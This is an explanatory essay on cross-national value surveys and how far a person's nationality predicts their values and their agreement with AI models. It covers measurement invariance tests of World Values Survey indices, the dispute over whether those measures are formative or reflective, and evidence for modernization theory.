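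The estimates also depend on which countries take part. When Palikot and colleagues added data from the European Values Study, which gave Western countries more weight, the new results correlated with the old ones at only 0.60. The estimates may also change over time. Scimex's *Are the world's cultures growing apart?* describes an analysis by Joshua Conrad Jackson and Danila Medvedev of WVS data from more than 400,000 people in 76 countries. It found that over 40 years, high-income Western countries grew more distinct from the rest of the world, while countries in the same region grew more alike. If that continues, knowing that someone is Swedish rather than Jordanian may become more useful for predicting her values, while knowing that she is Swedish rather than Danish may become less useful.

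### What the country average adds to a guess

Suppose a developer wants to guess a user's answer to the ten-point question above. If the developer knows only the average for all countries, the typical error is the standard deviation of everyone's answers, √5.0, or 2.24 points. If the developer knows the user's country and guesses its average, the typical error is the standard deviation within countries, √4.4, or 2.10 points. In general:

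error with the country average = error without it × √(1 − intraclass correlation)

If country accounts for 12 percent of the variation in people's values, predicting a person's values from their country's average, rather than the average across all countries, cuts the typical error by about 6 percent. If country accounts for 30 percent, the error falls by about 16 percent. Country would have to account for 75 percent of the variation to halve the error.

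Comparing two people also shows this. Suppose two countries' averages differ by half of the standard deviation within each country, and answers follow a bell curve. A random person from the higher-scoring country then outscores a random person from the lower-scoring one about 64 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if the countries did not differ. The table shows both calculations for the subjects that Palikot and colleagues studied. The last column assumes that the two countries are an average distance apart.

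| Subject | Variation between countries | Cut in typical error | Chance that the person from the higher country scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexuality | 31% | 17% | 70% |
| Religion | 26% | 14% | 68% |
| Corruption | 17% | 9% | 64% |
| Migration | 17% | 9% | 64% |
| Economy | 13% | 7% | 62% |
| Science and technology | 9% | 5% | 60% |

People from countries at opposite extremes are easier to tell apart. Suppose one country's average is two standard deviations above the mean of all national averages and another's is two below. If 12 percent of the variation is between countries, a person from the first would outscore a person from the second 85 percent of the time. With 31 percent, it would be 97 percent of the time. A random Swede is quite likely to be more accepting of homosexuality than a random Armenian. But a developer serving a Swede usually needs to know how she differs from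 other Swedes, which her nationality can't show.

These figures somewhat understate how much country predicts, because survey noise adds variation within countries that no information about a person could predict. If half of the variation within countries were noise, an intraclass correlation of 12 percent would mean that country accounts for 21 percent of the real variation, and using the country average would cut the error in guessing a person's real value by 11 percent instead of 6. That gain is still modest, and it is roughly the most a model can get from a prompt that names only the user's country, however much the model knows about that country.

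### The case for nations

Christian Welzel, one of the two creators of the cultural map, has defended nations against the criticism that they explain too little about people's values. In *On "Nationology"*, Akaliyski, Welzel and colleagues (2021) argue that culture is collective by definition, so differences between individuals are the wrong test of it. They compare a national culture to a gravitational field that draws people towards its centre, and they find in WVS data that individuals cluster in concentric circles around their country's average.

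They also averaged people's answers by town and by region within each country. Nations accounted for most of the variation between these local averages. When they plotted various groups from five large countries, the groups formed distinct national clusters. Ethnic, linguistic, religious and socio-demographic groups added almost nothing to what nationality explained.

The same data can produce both this result and Fischer and Schwartz's, though the two may seem to contradict each other. Suppose that 12 percent of the variation in a score lies between countries, 3 percent between towns in the same country, and 85 percent between people in the same town. If we average the scores of 50 people in each town, the variation between people shrinks to a fiftieth, from 85 to 1.7, while the other two parts stay the same. The total is then 12 + 3 + 1.7 = 16.7, and countries account for 12 / 16.7, or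 72 percent, of it. Averaging doesn't make any one resident's score easier to guess.

Akaliyski and colleagues call the effect of averaging people's answers within a country the "miracle of aggregation", and they treat the variation it removes as random noise and arbitrary individual differences. That is reasonable for studying nations, but a personal assistant needs much of the information that averaging removes, such as whether a user is devout in a secular country.

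The two sides also make different comparisons. Akaliyski and colleagues compare nationality with other group labels, and it may well be the most informative of them. Fischer and Schwartz compare the variation between countries with the total variation between people. Nationality could therefore be the most informative label and still leave nearly 90 percent of the variation in people's values unexplained.

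*Comparative Culturology and Cross-Cultural Psychology* argues that the study of societies and the study of individuals are separate fields that can't use the same methods of validation, and that neither should impose its methods on the other. This argument defends national scores against criticisms based on how individuals vary, but it doesn't support using those scores to infer one user's values.

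### Agreement with AI models across Europe

The studies above examine how much countries explain people's values, while *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (Wightman, Bied and De Bie, 2026) examines how much they explain people's agreement with AI models. The researchers, at Ghent University, used the 2023–2024 round of the European Social Survey, which has 50,116 respondents in 29 European countries and Israel. They chose 47 questions on subjects such as trust, climate change, gender equality and gay rights, including the 21 Schwartz items.

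They put the questions in English to ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Mistral, counting one Mistral model twice because they ran it at two levels of reasoning effort. Each model answered every question 20 times, and the researchers took its most common answer. They dropped eight questions that at least one model had refused every time. For each remaining question, they scored how close a respondent was to a model:

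agreement = 1 − |respondent's answer − model's answer| / length of the scale

They averaged these scores over all the questions to give each respondent one score per model. The average across respondents ranged from 0.58 for two of the models to 0.75 for Claude Opus 4.7.

Wightman and colleagues then tried to predict these scores for people whose data they had not used to fit the predictions. Country alone explained between 7.3 percent (Mistral Large) and 27.8 percent (Claude Opus 4.6) of the variation, with the other eight models falling between 15 and 22 percent. Country explained about as much as, or more than, 15 socio-demographic variables combined, including education, income, occupation, religion, gender, generation and time spent online. Together, country and all 15 variables explained between 27.8 percent (DeepSeek V4) and 42.8 percent (Claude Opus 4.7).

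When the researchers used only the Schwartz items, country explained a much smaller share of the variation for the GPT and DeepSeek models and both settings of Mistral Medium, and its share also fell relative to that of the socio-demographic variables. Country explained much more than those variables only for Claude Opus 4.6. Wightman and colleagues suggest that the broader questions may partly capture a country's political climate and media, while the Schwartz items ask about more abstract values. This fits with Fischer and Schwartz finding an average of about 10 percent for values, while Palikot and colleagues found higher figures for religion and sexuality.

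The Ghent figure of 27.8 percent is the share of variation in Europeans' agreement with a model that nationality explains, not the share of variation in their values. It could understate or overstate nationality's role in values. If a model chooses the middle of a scale, people at opposite ends get the same agreement score, which hides a large difference in their values. Averaging dozens of questions can also make countries look more important than they are on any single question, because individual quirks partly cancel while consistent national differences remain.

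The respondents and their answers were the same for all ten models, yet the share explained by country was almost four times as high for one model as for another, so the difference must come from the models. For the models with the highest and lowest shares, Claude Opus 4.6 and Mistral Large, people who gave more extreme answers had distinctly lower agreement scores, so those scores partly reflect how people use a response scale.

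Wightman and colleagues also checked whether countries differed only because some have, for example, more graduates or more religious people. They reweighted the respondents so that every country had roughly the same mix of the 15 characteristics. The spread of country averages barely changed. For GPT-5.5, the standard deviation of those averages fell from 0.0249 to 0.0241. Some imbalance remained, especially in religious denomination, but the result supports Akaliyski and colleagues' view that a country's values depend on more than its mix of social groups.

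Akaliyski and colleagues found that other groupings explained almost nothing beyond nationality, but in the Ghent data they added a good deal. The two studies explain different things, and the Ghent study covers mostly European countries, so it leaves out many of the world's largest national differences. The Ghent result is more relevant for a developer who wants to predict whether a European user will agree with a model.

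### Religion, class, region and migration

In the Ghent study, average agreement with the ten models differed between groups, but most of the gaps were smaller than the gap between the countries at the two extremes.

| Groups compared | Gap in average agreement |
|---|---|
| Sweden and Bulgaria | 0.090 |
| Protestants, and Muslims and Eastern Orthodox Christians | 0.051 |
| People most and least comfortable on their household income | 0.039 |
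| Women and men | 0.010 |
| People with Western and non-Western immigration backgrounds | 0.007 |

Religion produced the widest gap of any socio-demographic characteristic. Wightman and colleagues suggest this may be because several questions are about gender equality and gay rights, which most of the models either supported or refused to discuss. The gap might be smaller with other questions.

Nationality seems to shape values more than membership of a world religion does. *Nations Versus Religions* (2014) compared the average answers of 121 religious groups in 56 countries to 16 WVS questions about personal values and the values people want for children. It found that nation had a much stronger influence than religion. A developer would therefore be unwise to use the same "Muslim" profile in Indonesia and Germany. But this study, too, compared group averages, not individual believers.

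Class differences were smaller than religious ones but very consistent. People with more education, higher incomes and white-collar jobs agreed more with the models, and people who had grown up with financial difficulties agreed less. These patterns were broadly similar across Europe. Predictions that let the effect of each characteristic vary by country, or depend on other characteristics, were only moderately better than those that added the effects up. A model tuned to match the average Bulgarian could therefore still suit well-off Bulgarians better than poor ones.

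The evidence on regions is more limited. Akaliyski and colleagues' results imply that regions of the same country usually resemble one another more than they resemble regions abroad. In the Ghent study, agreement with the models did not rise or fall steadily from city to countryside, although people on farms or in the open countryside agreed most.

Migration can also make the country label itself ambiguous. If the Russian woman from the opening example had moved to Berlin as a child, a developer would have to choose between the Russian and German averages, and perhaps neither would fit her. Some studies avoid this problem by excluding migrants. Ralston, Egri and colleagues (2011), in *A Twenty-First Century Assessment of Values Across the Global Workforce*, published value scores for managers and professionals in 50 societies. They included only people who were born in the country, spent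 most of their first 15 years there and still lived there. This makes sense for describing a national culture, but the scores don't cover people who have moved from one country to another.

Adding more labels doesn't solve the problem either. Even with country and all 15 characteristics, Wightman and colleagues left at least 57 percent of the variation in agreement unexplained. In *Endogenous Partitions*, Desmet, Ortuño-Ortín and Wacziarg (2023) ignored identity labels and sorted WVS respondents from 81 countries into groups whose members' answers were as similar as possible. These groups captured differences in values better than predefined traits such as gender did. This is partly because the researchers built the groups from the answers, but it suggests that users' own answers to a few questions could give a developer more information about their values than a longer list of labels.

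## Do the survey questions measure the same thing in every country?

Most of the survey questions behind the cultural map probably don't measure exactly the same thing in every country. When researchers test whether they do, the questions usually fail. The three questions about homosexuality, abortion and divorce come closest to working the same way everywhere.

People in different countries may understand the questions and use the answer scales differently, which complicates every comparison between countries. About a tenth of the variation in values lies between countries, and even that may come partly from these differences.

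Pollsters asked Russians to choose between a good democracy and a strong economy, but the meaning of their answers depends on what they think democracy is. In the sixth wave of the WVS, interviewers in 60 countries asked how essential certain things are to democracy, including free elections, civil rights, the army taking over when the government is incompetent, and people obeying their rulers. Political scientists call the last two "authoritarian notions of democracy". *Comparability of Formative Measures in Cross-National Surveys* (Sokolov, 2021) connects such notions with the puzzle of wide support for democracy in countries that don't have it. A Russian who thinks of democracy as obedience to good rulers could give the same answer as the woman from the opening example and want nearly the opposite kind of government.

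Methodologists check whether survey questions have measurement invariance, which means that people with the same underlying value give the same answers on average, whatever country they live in.

### How a value becomes an answer

The usual test starts from an equation for a single answer:

y_ijg = ν_jg + λ_jg · η_ig + ε_ijg

- y_ijg is the answer that person i in country g gives to question j.
- η_ig (eta) is that person's position on the underlying value, which nobody can observe directly.
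- λ_jg (lambda) is the question's loading in that country. It is the number of points by which the expected answer rises when η rises by one unit.
- ν_jg (nu) is the question's intercept in that country, the expected answer from someone whose η is zero.
- ε_ijg (epsilon) is the noise in this one answer, which averages out to zero over many people.

Both ν and λ carry the subscript g, so each country can have its own. Measurement invariance means that they don't differ.

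Suppose that η is a person's acceptance of sexual freedom, with zero as the average and one unit as one standard deviation. The question is whether homosexuality is justifiable, on a scale from 1 to 10. In country A the intercept is 5 and the loading is 2. In country B the loading is also 2, but people are wary of sounding tolerant in front of an interviewer, so the intercept is 3.5. Two women, one in each country, both have an η of 1. The expected answers are:

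Country A: 5 + 2 × 1 = 7

Country B: 3.5 + 2 × 1 = 5.5

A researcher who used country A's parameters to interpret the second woman's 5.5 would estimate her η as (5.5 − 5) / 2, or 0.25. She would seem only slightly more tolerant than average, when she is actually one standard deviation above it.

Interviewing more people shrinks the effect of ε, but country B's average stays 1.5 points too low because everyone there has the lower intercept. Published margins of error don't include this kind of bias.

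If the loadings differ as well, no single correction works for everyone. If the loading in country B were 1, the gap between two women would be 2.5 points if both had an η of 1, but 0.5 points if both had an η of −1.

### Three levels of invariance

Researchers test for invariance at three levels, each more demanding than the last. *A Cross-Country and Cross-Time Comparison of the Human Values Measurements* (Davidov, 2008) explains what each level requires and allows.

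| Level | What has to be the same in every country | What researchers can then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which questions go with which value | No numbers yet, only whether the same value seems to exist |
| Metric | The loadings as well | How the value relates to other things, such as age or voting |
| Scalar | The intercepts as well | National averages, and people in different countries |

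The cultural map compares national averages, which requires scalar invariance. Interpreting the distance that Tao and colleagues measured between GPT-4o and Jordan also requires it, along with the assumption that a model's answers can be read like a person's. Comparing a user with others in her country requires weaker assumptions, because they all share an intercept.

The standard test is multi-group confirmatory factor analysis. The researcher specifies in advance which questions belong to which factor, and a program finds the loadings and intercepts that best reproduce the observed answers. The researcher fits the model three times, first with separate loadings and intercepts for each country, then with the same loadings in every country, then with the same intercepts too. If the model fits the data much worse at one step than at the step before, the questions fail at that level.

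Two indices describe how well the model fits. The comparative fit index (CFI) should be close to 1, usually above 0.90 or 0.95. The root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA) should be below about 0.05. Under a common rule, invariance fails if the CFI falls by more than 0.01 and the RMSEA rises by more than 0.015 from one step to the next.

These cut-offs are conventions, and they can mislead in samples as large as those of the WVS. In one simulation, an RMSEA cut-off of 0.05 almost never rejected even badly wrong models once there were 800 respondents. The older chi-square test, by contrast, rejects models over trivial differences when samples are large.

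Exact equality is also hard to achieve across dozens of countries. Marsh (2016) notes in *What to do when scalar invariance fails* that the tests usually fail when researchers compare many groups, and Meitinger, Davidov and colleagues (2020) warn that without scalar invariance, nobody can confidently rank countries by their averages.

A newer Bayesian method therefore tests for approximate invariance. It lets each country's loadings and intercepts differ a little from the average, and the researcher sets how much by choosing a "prior variance". A prior variance of 0.01 means the researcher expects 95 percent of the differences to be smaller than about 0.2, and a variance of 0.05 raises that figure to about 0.44. Model fit is measured with a posterior predictive p-value, which is around 0.5 when the model fits very well and close to zero when it doesn't fit.

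### Tests of the map and of its successor

Alemán and Woods (2016), in *Value Orientations From the World Values Survey*, used WVS data from 1981 to 2014 to test both axes of the cultural map and the two dimensions that Welzel later replaced them with, secular and emancipative values. They found little evidence that the map's axes, traditional versus secular-rational and survival versus self-expression, exist in ordinary people's answers. Welzel's dimensions did better but were still imperfect, and they seemed comparable only among a small number of rich democracies.

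Their test of emancipative values used only eleven of the index's twelve questions and two of its four components. They reported results for only four of Welzel's ten cultural zones, three of which were represented by one country each. In *The Index of Emancipative Values*, Sokolov (2018) repeated the test with the full index and all ten zones.

The emancipative values index has four components with three questions each. "Autonomy" covers whether children should learn independence and imagination rather than obedience. "Equality" covers women's claim to education, jobs and political office. "Choice" covers divorce, abortion and homosexuality, and "voice" covers free speech and having a say in government, at work and in the community.

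Sokolov first pooled 306,406 respondents from 99 countries, surveyed between 1995 and 2014. The model's fit was mediocre, with a CFI of 0.905 and an RMSEA of 0.041. He then analysed each zone separately, using 86,272 respondents from the sixth wave. The table shows how much the results varied. The last column shows how strongly each component is related to the whole index.

| Component | Lowest and highest question loading in any zone | Lowest and highest tie to the overall index |
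|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 0.08 to 0.92 | Not significant to 0.83 |
| Equality | 0.12 to 0.89 | 0.07 to 0.61 |
| Choice | 0.46 to 0.91 | Not significant to 0.81 |
| Voice | −0.39 to 1.00 | Not significant to 0.98 |

Even these figures make the index look better than it is, because Sokolov had to drop some questions in some zones before the program could produce an answer. He dropped the free speech question in five of the ten zones. He kept it in sub-Saharan Africa, but its loading there was negative, so people who gave priority to free speech scored lower on "voice". The index therefore failed at the configural level, the lowest of the three. Neither exact nor approximate tests of loadings and intercepts can establish that a measure is comparable if it fails at that level.

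Part of the failure comes from the question format. For "voice" and "autonomy", respondents pick a few goals or qualities from a list, so choosing one leaves less room for the others. Ordinary factor analysis handles such answers badly, as Sokolov acknowledges. But "equality" failed too, even though it uses ordinary agree-or-disagree questions. In sub-Saharan Africa its link to the overall index was 0.07, so a researcher could have inferred almost nothing about a respondent's emancipative values as a whole from her views on women's equality.

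### The three questions that hold up

"Choice" was the only component with solid loadings in every zone, but whether it is comparable depends on the test. The exact test rejected it. Across the ten zones, the CFI fell from 1.000 to 0.911 when the loadings had to be equal, and to 0.557 when the intercepts did. (The perfect starting value means nothing, because a model with one factor and three questions always fits perfectly.)

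The questions did better on the approximate test, which Sokolov ran across countries in each wave with a prior variance of 0.05. They passed in four of the six waves. In the fourth wave, they passed after he removed Algeria, Bangladesh, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. The result for the sixth wave was borderline until he removed Bahrain, Jordan, Lebanon, Morocco, Pakistan and Palestine.

In most of these countries, people's views of homosexuality were only loosely related to their views of abortion and divorce. Sokolov attributes this to religious law, which treats homosexuality as a crime but permits abortion and divorce in some circumstances. The results for Pakistan are a reason for some caution about this explanation. Pakistan's loading for homosexuality rose from 0.01 in the fourth wave to 1.13 in the sixth, about ten years later, and it is hard to believe that the meaning of the question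 changed that much.

The problem is fairly small for ranking countries. Sokolov adjusted the country averages for the differences in loadings and intercepts, and the adjusted averages correlated with the raw ones at 0.905 to 0.935 in three of the four most recent waves and at about 0.82 in the other.

Misreporting can distort the measurement of an individual's values much more than a national average. The supplement to *The Index of Emancipative Values* describes a woman in a Muslim-majority country who privately accepts homosexuality but tells the interviewer that it is never justifiable, because she fears social pressure. Sokolov points out that her answer barely distorts the national average, since tolerance in her country is low. But a developer who relied on either her answer or the national average would wrongly conclude that she rejects homosexuality.

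### How Schwartz's questionnaire compares

Schwartz's questionnaire has done better in these tests, though not at first. Davidov tested the 21-item version with 47,537 people in the second round of the European Social Survey. It failed at the configural and metric levels across all 25 countries. The loadings were equal across a group of 14 countries, but only after he merged some neighbouring values, reducing the ten values to seven. He concluded that researchers could compare averages only across an even smaller group of countries.

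Surveys may be more reliable for tracking change within a country than for comparing countries. Davidov checked 19 countries that took part in both of the first two rounds and established equal loadings and intercepts between rounds in all of them, although he had to modify the model in ten. Sokolov mentions a similar result for the four-item post-materialist index, which is one of the map's ten questions. In a study of ten Western European countries, the index measured the same thing from 1976 to 1997 in every country except Denmark, but it did not measure the same thing across countries.

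Schwartz responded to the early failures by writing a refined questionnaire that distinguishes 19 values. Sokolov reports that Jan Cieciuch and colleagues have since found these values approximately invariant across countries. This is the best result for any of the general values questionnaires discussed here. But much of the evidence comes from Europe, where countries are more alike than they are worldwide, so Schwartz's questions have had an easier test than Welzel's.

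The structure of Schwartz's values may be different outside rich countries. His circle divides values in two ways. The first separates values that serve oneself, such as achievement and stimulation, from values that serve others, such as benevolence and conformity. The second separates values of growth, such as self-direction and universalism, from values of self-protection, such as security and power. *Relations Among Higher Order Values Around the World* reports that the first division appears in most countries, but the second is pronounced only in more economically developed ones. A developer would therefore have better grounds in Sweden than in Ghana for assuming that a user who cares about security cares less about universalism.

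### Response styles, translation and inflated correlations

Response habits can produce different survey scores in countries whose people hold the same opinions. Sokolov gives an example with a four-point question, on which 3 means "agree" and 4 means "strongly agree". Nearly everyone in two countries is equally favourable, so the average should be about 3.5 in both. If people in the first country prefer extreme answers and people in the second avoid them, the first average will move towards 4 and the second towards 3. This can create a gap of up to one point, which is a third of the scale's range.

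He adds that differences this large are unusual, and research on response styles often finds small differences between countries. But in his 2021 analysis of authoritarian notions of democracy, a country's general tendency to agree with survey statements could account for 26 percent of the variation between national averages on whether religious authorities should interpret the laws, while average religiosity accounted for 53 percent. These shares overlap, because countries where people agree more readily may also be more religious, but the comparison suggests that the averages reflect real beliefs more than response habits.

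Translation can cause sudden errors in single countries. The designers of the European Social Survey take care to translate questions exactly and match answer scales, but Davidov warns that this cannot guarantee comparability. Recorded attitudes to military rule in Vietnam, Albania and Iran changed between the third and fourth waves of the WVS, and Sokolov cites these changes as examples of odd national scores that may come from translation or from the organisations that supply the data. Analysts can spot such a jump, but a country whose translation has been wrong in the same way from the start would simply look unusual.

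Errors like these can also make attitudes seem more closely connected across countries than they are. If a habit of agreeing raises a country's average on two questions at once, the two averages will rise and fall together for reasons unrelated to values. Sokolov simulated this by generating 100,000 pairs of answers with a correlation of about 0.25 and dividing them at random into 100 imaginary countries. The country averages also correlated at about 0.25. He then added small errors that tended to push each country's two averages in the same direction, and the correlation between averages rose to 0.55.

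He chose these numbers to resemble a real case, in which "choice" and "voice" correlate at 0.22 among individuals and 0.62 across countries. The simulation suggests that shared errors could account for the whole difference.

That is possible, but the simulation makes it look easier than it is. Sokolov assigned people to countries at random, so his countries hardly differed. In units of the standard deviation among individuals, the country averages had a standard deviation of about 0.03, and the errors he added had one of 0.04. Real countries differ much more. If 12 percent of the variation in a value lies between countries, the standard deviation of their averages is about 0.35, and errors of 0.04 would raise the correlation only from 0.25 to about 0.26. The errors would have to be larger than the real differences between countries to raise it to 0.55.

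Adjusting for measurement error also had a modest effect in Sokolov's test with real data. Countries with stronger pro-choice values have fewer people who say they would fight for their country. The correlation was −0.50 with raw averages and −0.44 after he adjusted the pro-choice averages. He could adjust only "choice", so the effect on the other components could be greater. In 2021 he added that errors unrelated to the outcome usually weaken a relation rather than inflate it.

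### Welzel's defence

Welzel and Inglehart replied to Alemán and Woods in the same issue of the journal with *Misconceptions of Measurement Equivalence* (2016). They rejected the assumption that a measure is valid only if individuals' answers to its questions correlate. They argued that patterns among national averages exist in their own right, and that the real test of a measure is whether it predicts other things. By their count, their value measures account for 60 to 80 percent of the variation in several dozen indicators of development, cultural history and institutional performance across about 100 countries.

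They also argued that their critics had misunderstood what kind of measure it is. In what methodologists call a reflective measure, the underlying quality causes the answers. A fever, for example, raises the reading on every thermometer, so the readings should agree and a doctor can swap one thermometer for another. In a formative measure, the parts add up to the quality, as savings, property and pensions add up to a household's wealth. The parts needn't rise together, and leaving one out changes the total.

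Factor analysis and invariance tests assume a reflective measure, in which answers correlate because they share an underlying cause. If the emancipative values index is formative, meaning that its questions together define what it measures, the answers don't have to correlate, and it makes little sense to reject the index because they don't.

Maksim Rudnev, a sociologist who had tried to test the self-expression index himself, disagreed. In *Is measurement invariance just a nonsense?* (2016), he recalls that his models never converged because the countries differed so much. Welzel replied, in a response Rudnev posted as *Christian Welzel addresses my criticism* (2016), that researchers who insist on internal coherence end up discarding measures with strong links to the outside world.

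Sokolov's 2018 article challenged both parts of the defence. He doubted that the index is formative, because researchers don't treat its parts as irreplaceable. If the next wave of the WVS left out the questions on "voice", he argued, they would still estimate emancipative values from the other three components. That makes sense if the components are interchangeable measures of the same thing, like thermometers, but not if they add up to the thing being measured, like the parts of a household's wealth.

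He also showed that an index can predict an outcome well even when its components relate to that outcome in different ways. Across the 60 countries of the sixth wave, the full index accounted for 69 percent of the variation in a measure of effective democracy. "Choice" and "equality" alone accounted for 66 percent, and "voice" added nothing significant once either of them was in the model. In another simulation, he combined three components, one of which had a negative effect on the outcome. The combined score still predicted the outcome well and gave no sign of the negative effect.

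By 2021 Sokolov had come to accept formative measures in some cases. A person who thinks democracy means rule by the army needn't also think it means rule by clerics, so a count of such misunderstandings can be useful even if they are unrelated. But he noted that adding up answers requires strong assumptions: that the answers contain no error, that each should count equally, and that people in every country use the scale in the same way. A formative measure therefore isn't necessarily comparable across countries.

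### The arithmetic of closed-ended scales

In 2021 Welzel and colleagues added their side's strongest argument, which is that invariance tests can fail because of the arithmetic of answer scales, even when people everywhere understand the questions the same way.

Survey scales have a lowest and a highest answer, and this limits how much answers can vary:

largest possible variance = (average − lowest answer) × (highest answer − average)

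In Armenia, the average answer on whether homosexuality is justifiable was 1.13 on a scale from 1 to 10, so at least 87 percent of those who answered must have chosen 1, and the standard deviation was at most 1.07. In a country with an average of 5.5, the standard deviation could be as high as 4.5.

A question that nearly everyone answers the same way usually can't correlate strongly with another question. Suppose that 2 percent of people in a country accept homosexuality and 30 percent accept divorce. Even if everyone who accepts homosexuality also accepts divorce, the correlation between the two answers can't exceed 0.22. In a country where 30 percent accept each, it could be 1. A factor analysis would find a weak loading in the first country and perhaps a strong one in the second, though the questions might mean the same thing in both. This could also explain why Pakistan's loading was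 so unstable, if very few Pakistanis chose anything but the lowest answer.

Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues (2022), in *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research*, raised three objections. They said Welzel and colleagues had given no adequate reason to regard values as formative. They pointed out that some forms of factor analysis avoid the problem of crowded scales by treating answers as ordered categories and estimating the correlation between the attitudes behind them. They also argued that Welzel's preferred test, whether a measure predicts other things, already assumes the measure is comparable. For example, if people in poorer countries agree more readily with whatever an interviewer reads out, an index built from agree-or-disagree questions will correlate with national income even if values don't.

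The third objection is hard to answer, because either values or response habits could produce a strong correlation. The second also has some merit, but Sokolov treated nine of the twelve emancipative values questions as ordered categories, and the index still failed. Crowded scales tend to pull a loading towards zero, but crowding alone doesn't make it negative, and the free speech question's loading was negative in Africa.

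*Against the Mainstream* (2023), the rejoinder from Welzel's side, restates the argument about scales with a mathematical proof and an empirical illustration, and directs most of its criticism at the standard version of the test. Zhirkov and Welzel (2024), in *Rethinking Measurement Equivalence in Comparative Political Research*, then applied a Bayesian method to questions about sexual emancipation. They found that differences between countries in how strongly the answers correlate reflect little more than differences in how widely the answers vary. Sokolov's test of "choice" is open to this criticism because his software treated answers on the three ten-point scales as if they followed a bell curve, when in most countries they cluster at 1 or at a few other points.

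Welzel and his colleagues have shown that a failed test doesn't prove that people understand a question differently. But their critics are right that anyone comparing countries needs a reason to think people understand it the same way, and the fact that a measure predicts national outcomes is a weak reason. The case for comparing countries is strongest for "choice", which passed an approximate test in most countries and has a plausible statistical explanation for some of its failures. The evidence for "voice" and "autonomy" is poor.

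### What the dispute means for scoring one person

Even if Welzel's defence of the index is right, it does little to support using the scores for individual users, because it allows the index to be incoherent among individuals. He and Inglehart wrote that "the purpose of these constructs is not to measure internally convergent personality traits". Sokolov, whose later work is sympathetic to the approach, also says that it works better for countries than for individuals.

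If the index is formative, people with very different values can get the same score. The index is a simple average of its parts, so a user who fully supports "choice" and "equality" but doesn't support "autonomy" or "voice" at all would score 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. A user with exactly the opposite views would also score 0.5. A chatbot that adapted to this score would treat the two alike when they asked about abortion, even though only the first thinks it is justifiable.

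If the index is reflective, it is too imprecise to measure one person's values well. Welzel and Inglehart report that its components correlate more strongly with each other in countries with more education and technology, but even there Cronbach's alpha, their measure of internal consistency, doesn't exceed 0.65. If alpha is taken as an estimate of reliability, a value of 0.65 would give one person's score a 95 percent margin of error of about plus or minus 1.2 standard deviations. The margin would be wider in less developed countries.

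Tao and colleagues' method places every respondent on the cultural map using the same loadings and worldwide averages. If developers use it to place individuals and intercepts differ between countries, a Jordanian and a Finn with identical values will land in different places, and a model that adapts to their positions will treat them differently.

Developers can avoid much of this by using answers to individual questions instead of index scores, and by comparing each user with people who answered the same question in the same country and language. The Russian woman's answer about democracy would then at least be compared with answers that share its translation and national intercept. But the comparison wouldn't show what she means by democracy, so a chatbot helping with her essay would need to ask her.

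## Is the theory of modernization behind the cultural map sound?

The theory behind the cultural map is only partly sound. Values differ between rich and poor societies in roughly the ways it predicts. The evidence is weaker for its account of why values change, and weakest for its claim that new values bring democracy.

Inglehart and Welzel use the theory to explain countries' positions on the map and to forecast how they will move. Anyone who uses a label such as "survival values" therefore relies on part of that explanation.

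### Security, upbringing and inheritance

The theory starts from two hypotheses by Inglehart, which *Modernization, Cultural Change, and Democracy* restates. Under the scarcity hypothesis, people prioritize what they most urgently lack. Nearly everyone wants freedom, but people who worry about food or safety put those first. Inglehart calls economic and physical security "materialist" goals, and self-expression and quality of life "postmaterialist" ones.

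Under the socialization hypothesis, people form their basic values before adulthood and change them little afterwards. When a country grows rich, its values therefore change mainly as younger generations replace older ones. People raised in prosperity start to enter the electorate ten or fifteen years after the boom begins, and may need another decade or two to reach positions of power.

In the theory, people's values depend on how secure they feel, which depends on the welfare state and the general mood as well as on income. This makes the theory more realistic but harder to test, because its defenders can always explain materialist values in a rich country by saying that its people feel insecure.

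Inglehart and Welzel link each axis of the map to a stage of economic development. Industrialization moves societies from traditional to secular-rational values. When knowledge and services replace factory work, that shift slows down and societies move from survival to self-expression values. This happens because education, income and more varied contacts make people less dependent on others. Democracy comes last. Resources enable people to act on their own choices, self-expression values make them want to, and democratic rights entitle them to. Welzel's later work keeps this order but replaces self-expression values with emancipative values.

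*Modernization, Cultural Change, and the Persistence of Traditional Values* also found, across 65 societies, that a Protestant, Catholic, Orthodox, Confucian or communist past still shapes values even after economic development has changed them. Schools and mass media pass these differences on as part of a national culture. The values of rich countries moved in the same direction between 1981 and 2001, but according to the 2005 book they were as far apart at the end as at the start. The book also says that the process can reverse, as tends to happen when an economy collapses.

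### How well the theory predicts

In 1970, pollsters asked about these goals in Britain, France, West Germany, Italy, Belgium and the Netherlands. Materialists outnumbered postmaterialists by about four to one, but the gap was much smaller among the young. Inglehart predicted in 1971 that postmaterialism would spread as generations changed, and by the early 2000s the two groups were about equal in all six countries.

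Inglehart and Welzel find that older people are more materialist than younger people only in developed societies, so ageing alone can't explain the gap. That doesn't prove that a secure childhood is the cause, since young people in countries that grew rich also spent longer in school.

Inglehart and Welzel tried to predict where countries would fall on the map. Their model uses income per head five years before the survey, the share of workers in particular sectors, years of communist rule, and a constant for each of eight cultural zones. It accounts for more than 80 percent of the variation on each axis. They tested it on 65 societies surveyed between 1999 and 2001, 12 of them for the first time. The average society fell within a circle around its predicted position that covered about 2 percent of the map. If the map were square, the circle's radius would be about 8 percent of the map's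 width.

The model also predicted the share of people in each country who call religion very important and the share who think men have more right to a job than women. It missed by an average of 10.5 and 10.3 points, against 31 and 32 for numbers drawn at random. Random numbers are a weak baseline, though. If the true percentages were spread evenly from 0 to 100, random guesses would miss by 33 points on average, while guessing 50 for every country would miss by 25, which is still more than twice the model's error.

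Some of this accuracy comes from the zone constants, which measure how far a zone's values depart from what its economy would predict but don't explain why. A model can also predict values well from wealth and history even if the theory is wrong about how they produce those values.

### Does the postmaterialism scale measure a value?

Much of the evidence for generational change comes from a four-item index. Respondents choose their first and second priorities for their country from four goals: keeping order, fighting rising prices, giving people more say in government, and protecting free speech. Anyone who picks the first two goals counts as a materialist, anyone who picks the last two as a postmaterialist, and everyone else as mixed.

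If people chose at random, someone whose first choice was order would pick stable prices second a third of the time, because three goals remain. One person in six would be classified as a materialist, one in six as a postmaterialist, and the rest as mixed. If a single value guided people's choices, they should pick two goals of the same type more often than that.

Davis and Davenport (1999), in *Assessing the Validity of the Postmaterialism Index*, found that real answers were increasingly hard to tell apart from a chance baseline. They could hardly explain people's scores on the index or use them to predict views on political and social issues. The random patterns came from the United States, as *Postmaterialism in world societies* (1999) notes, so they may not hold everywhere.

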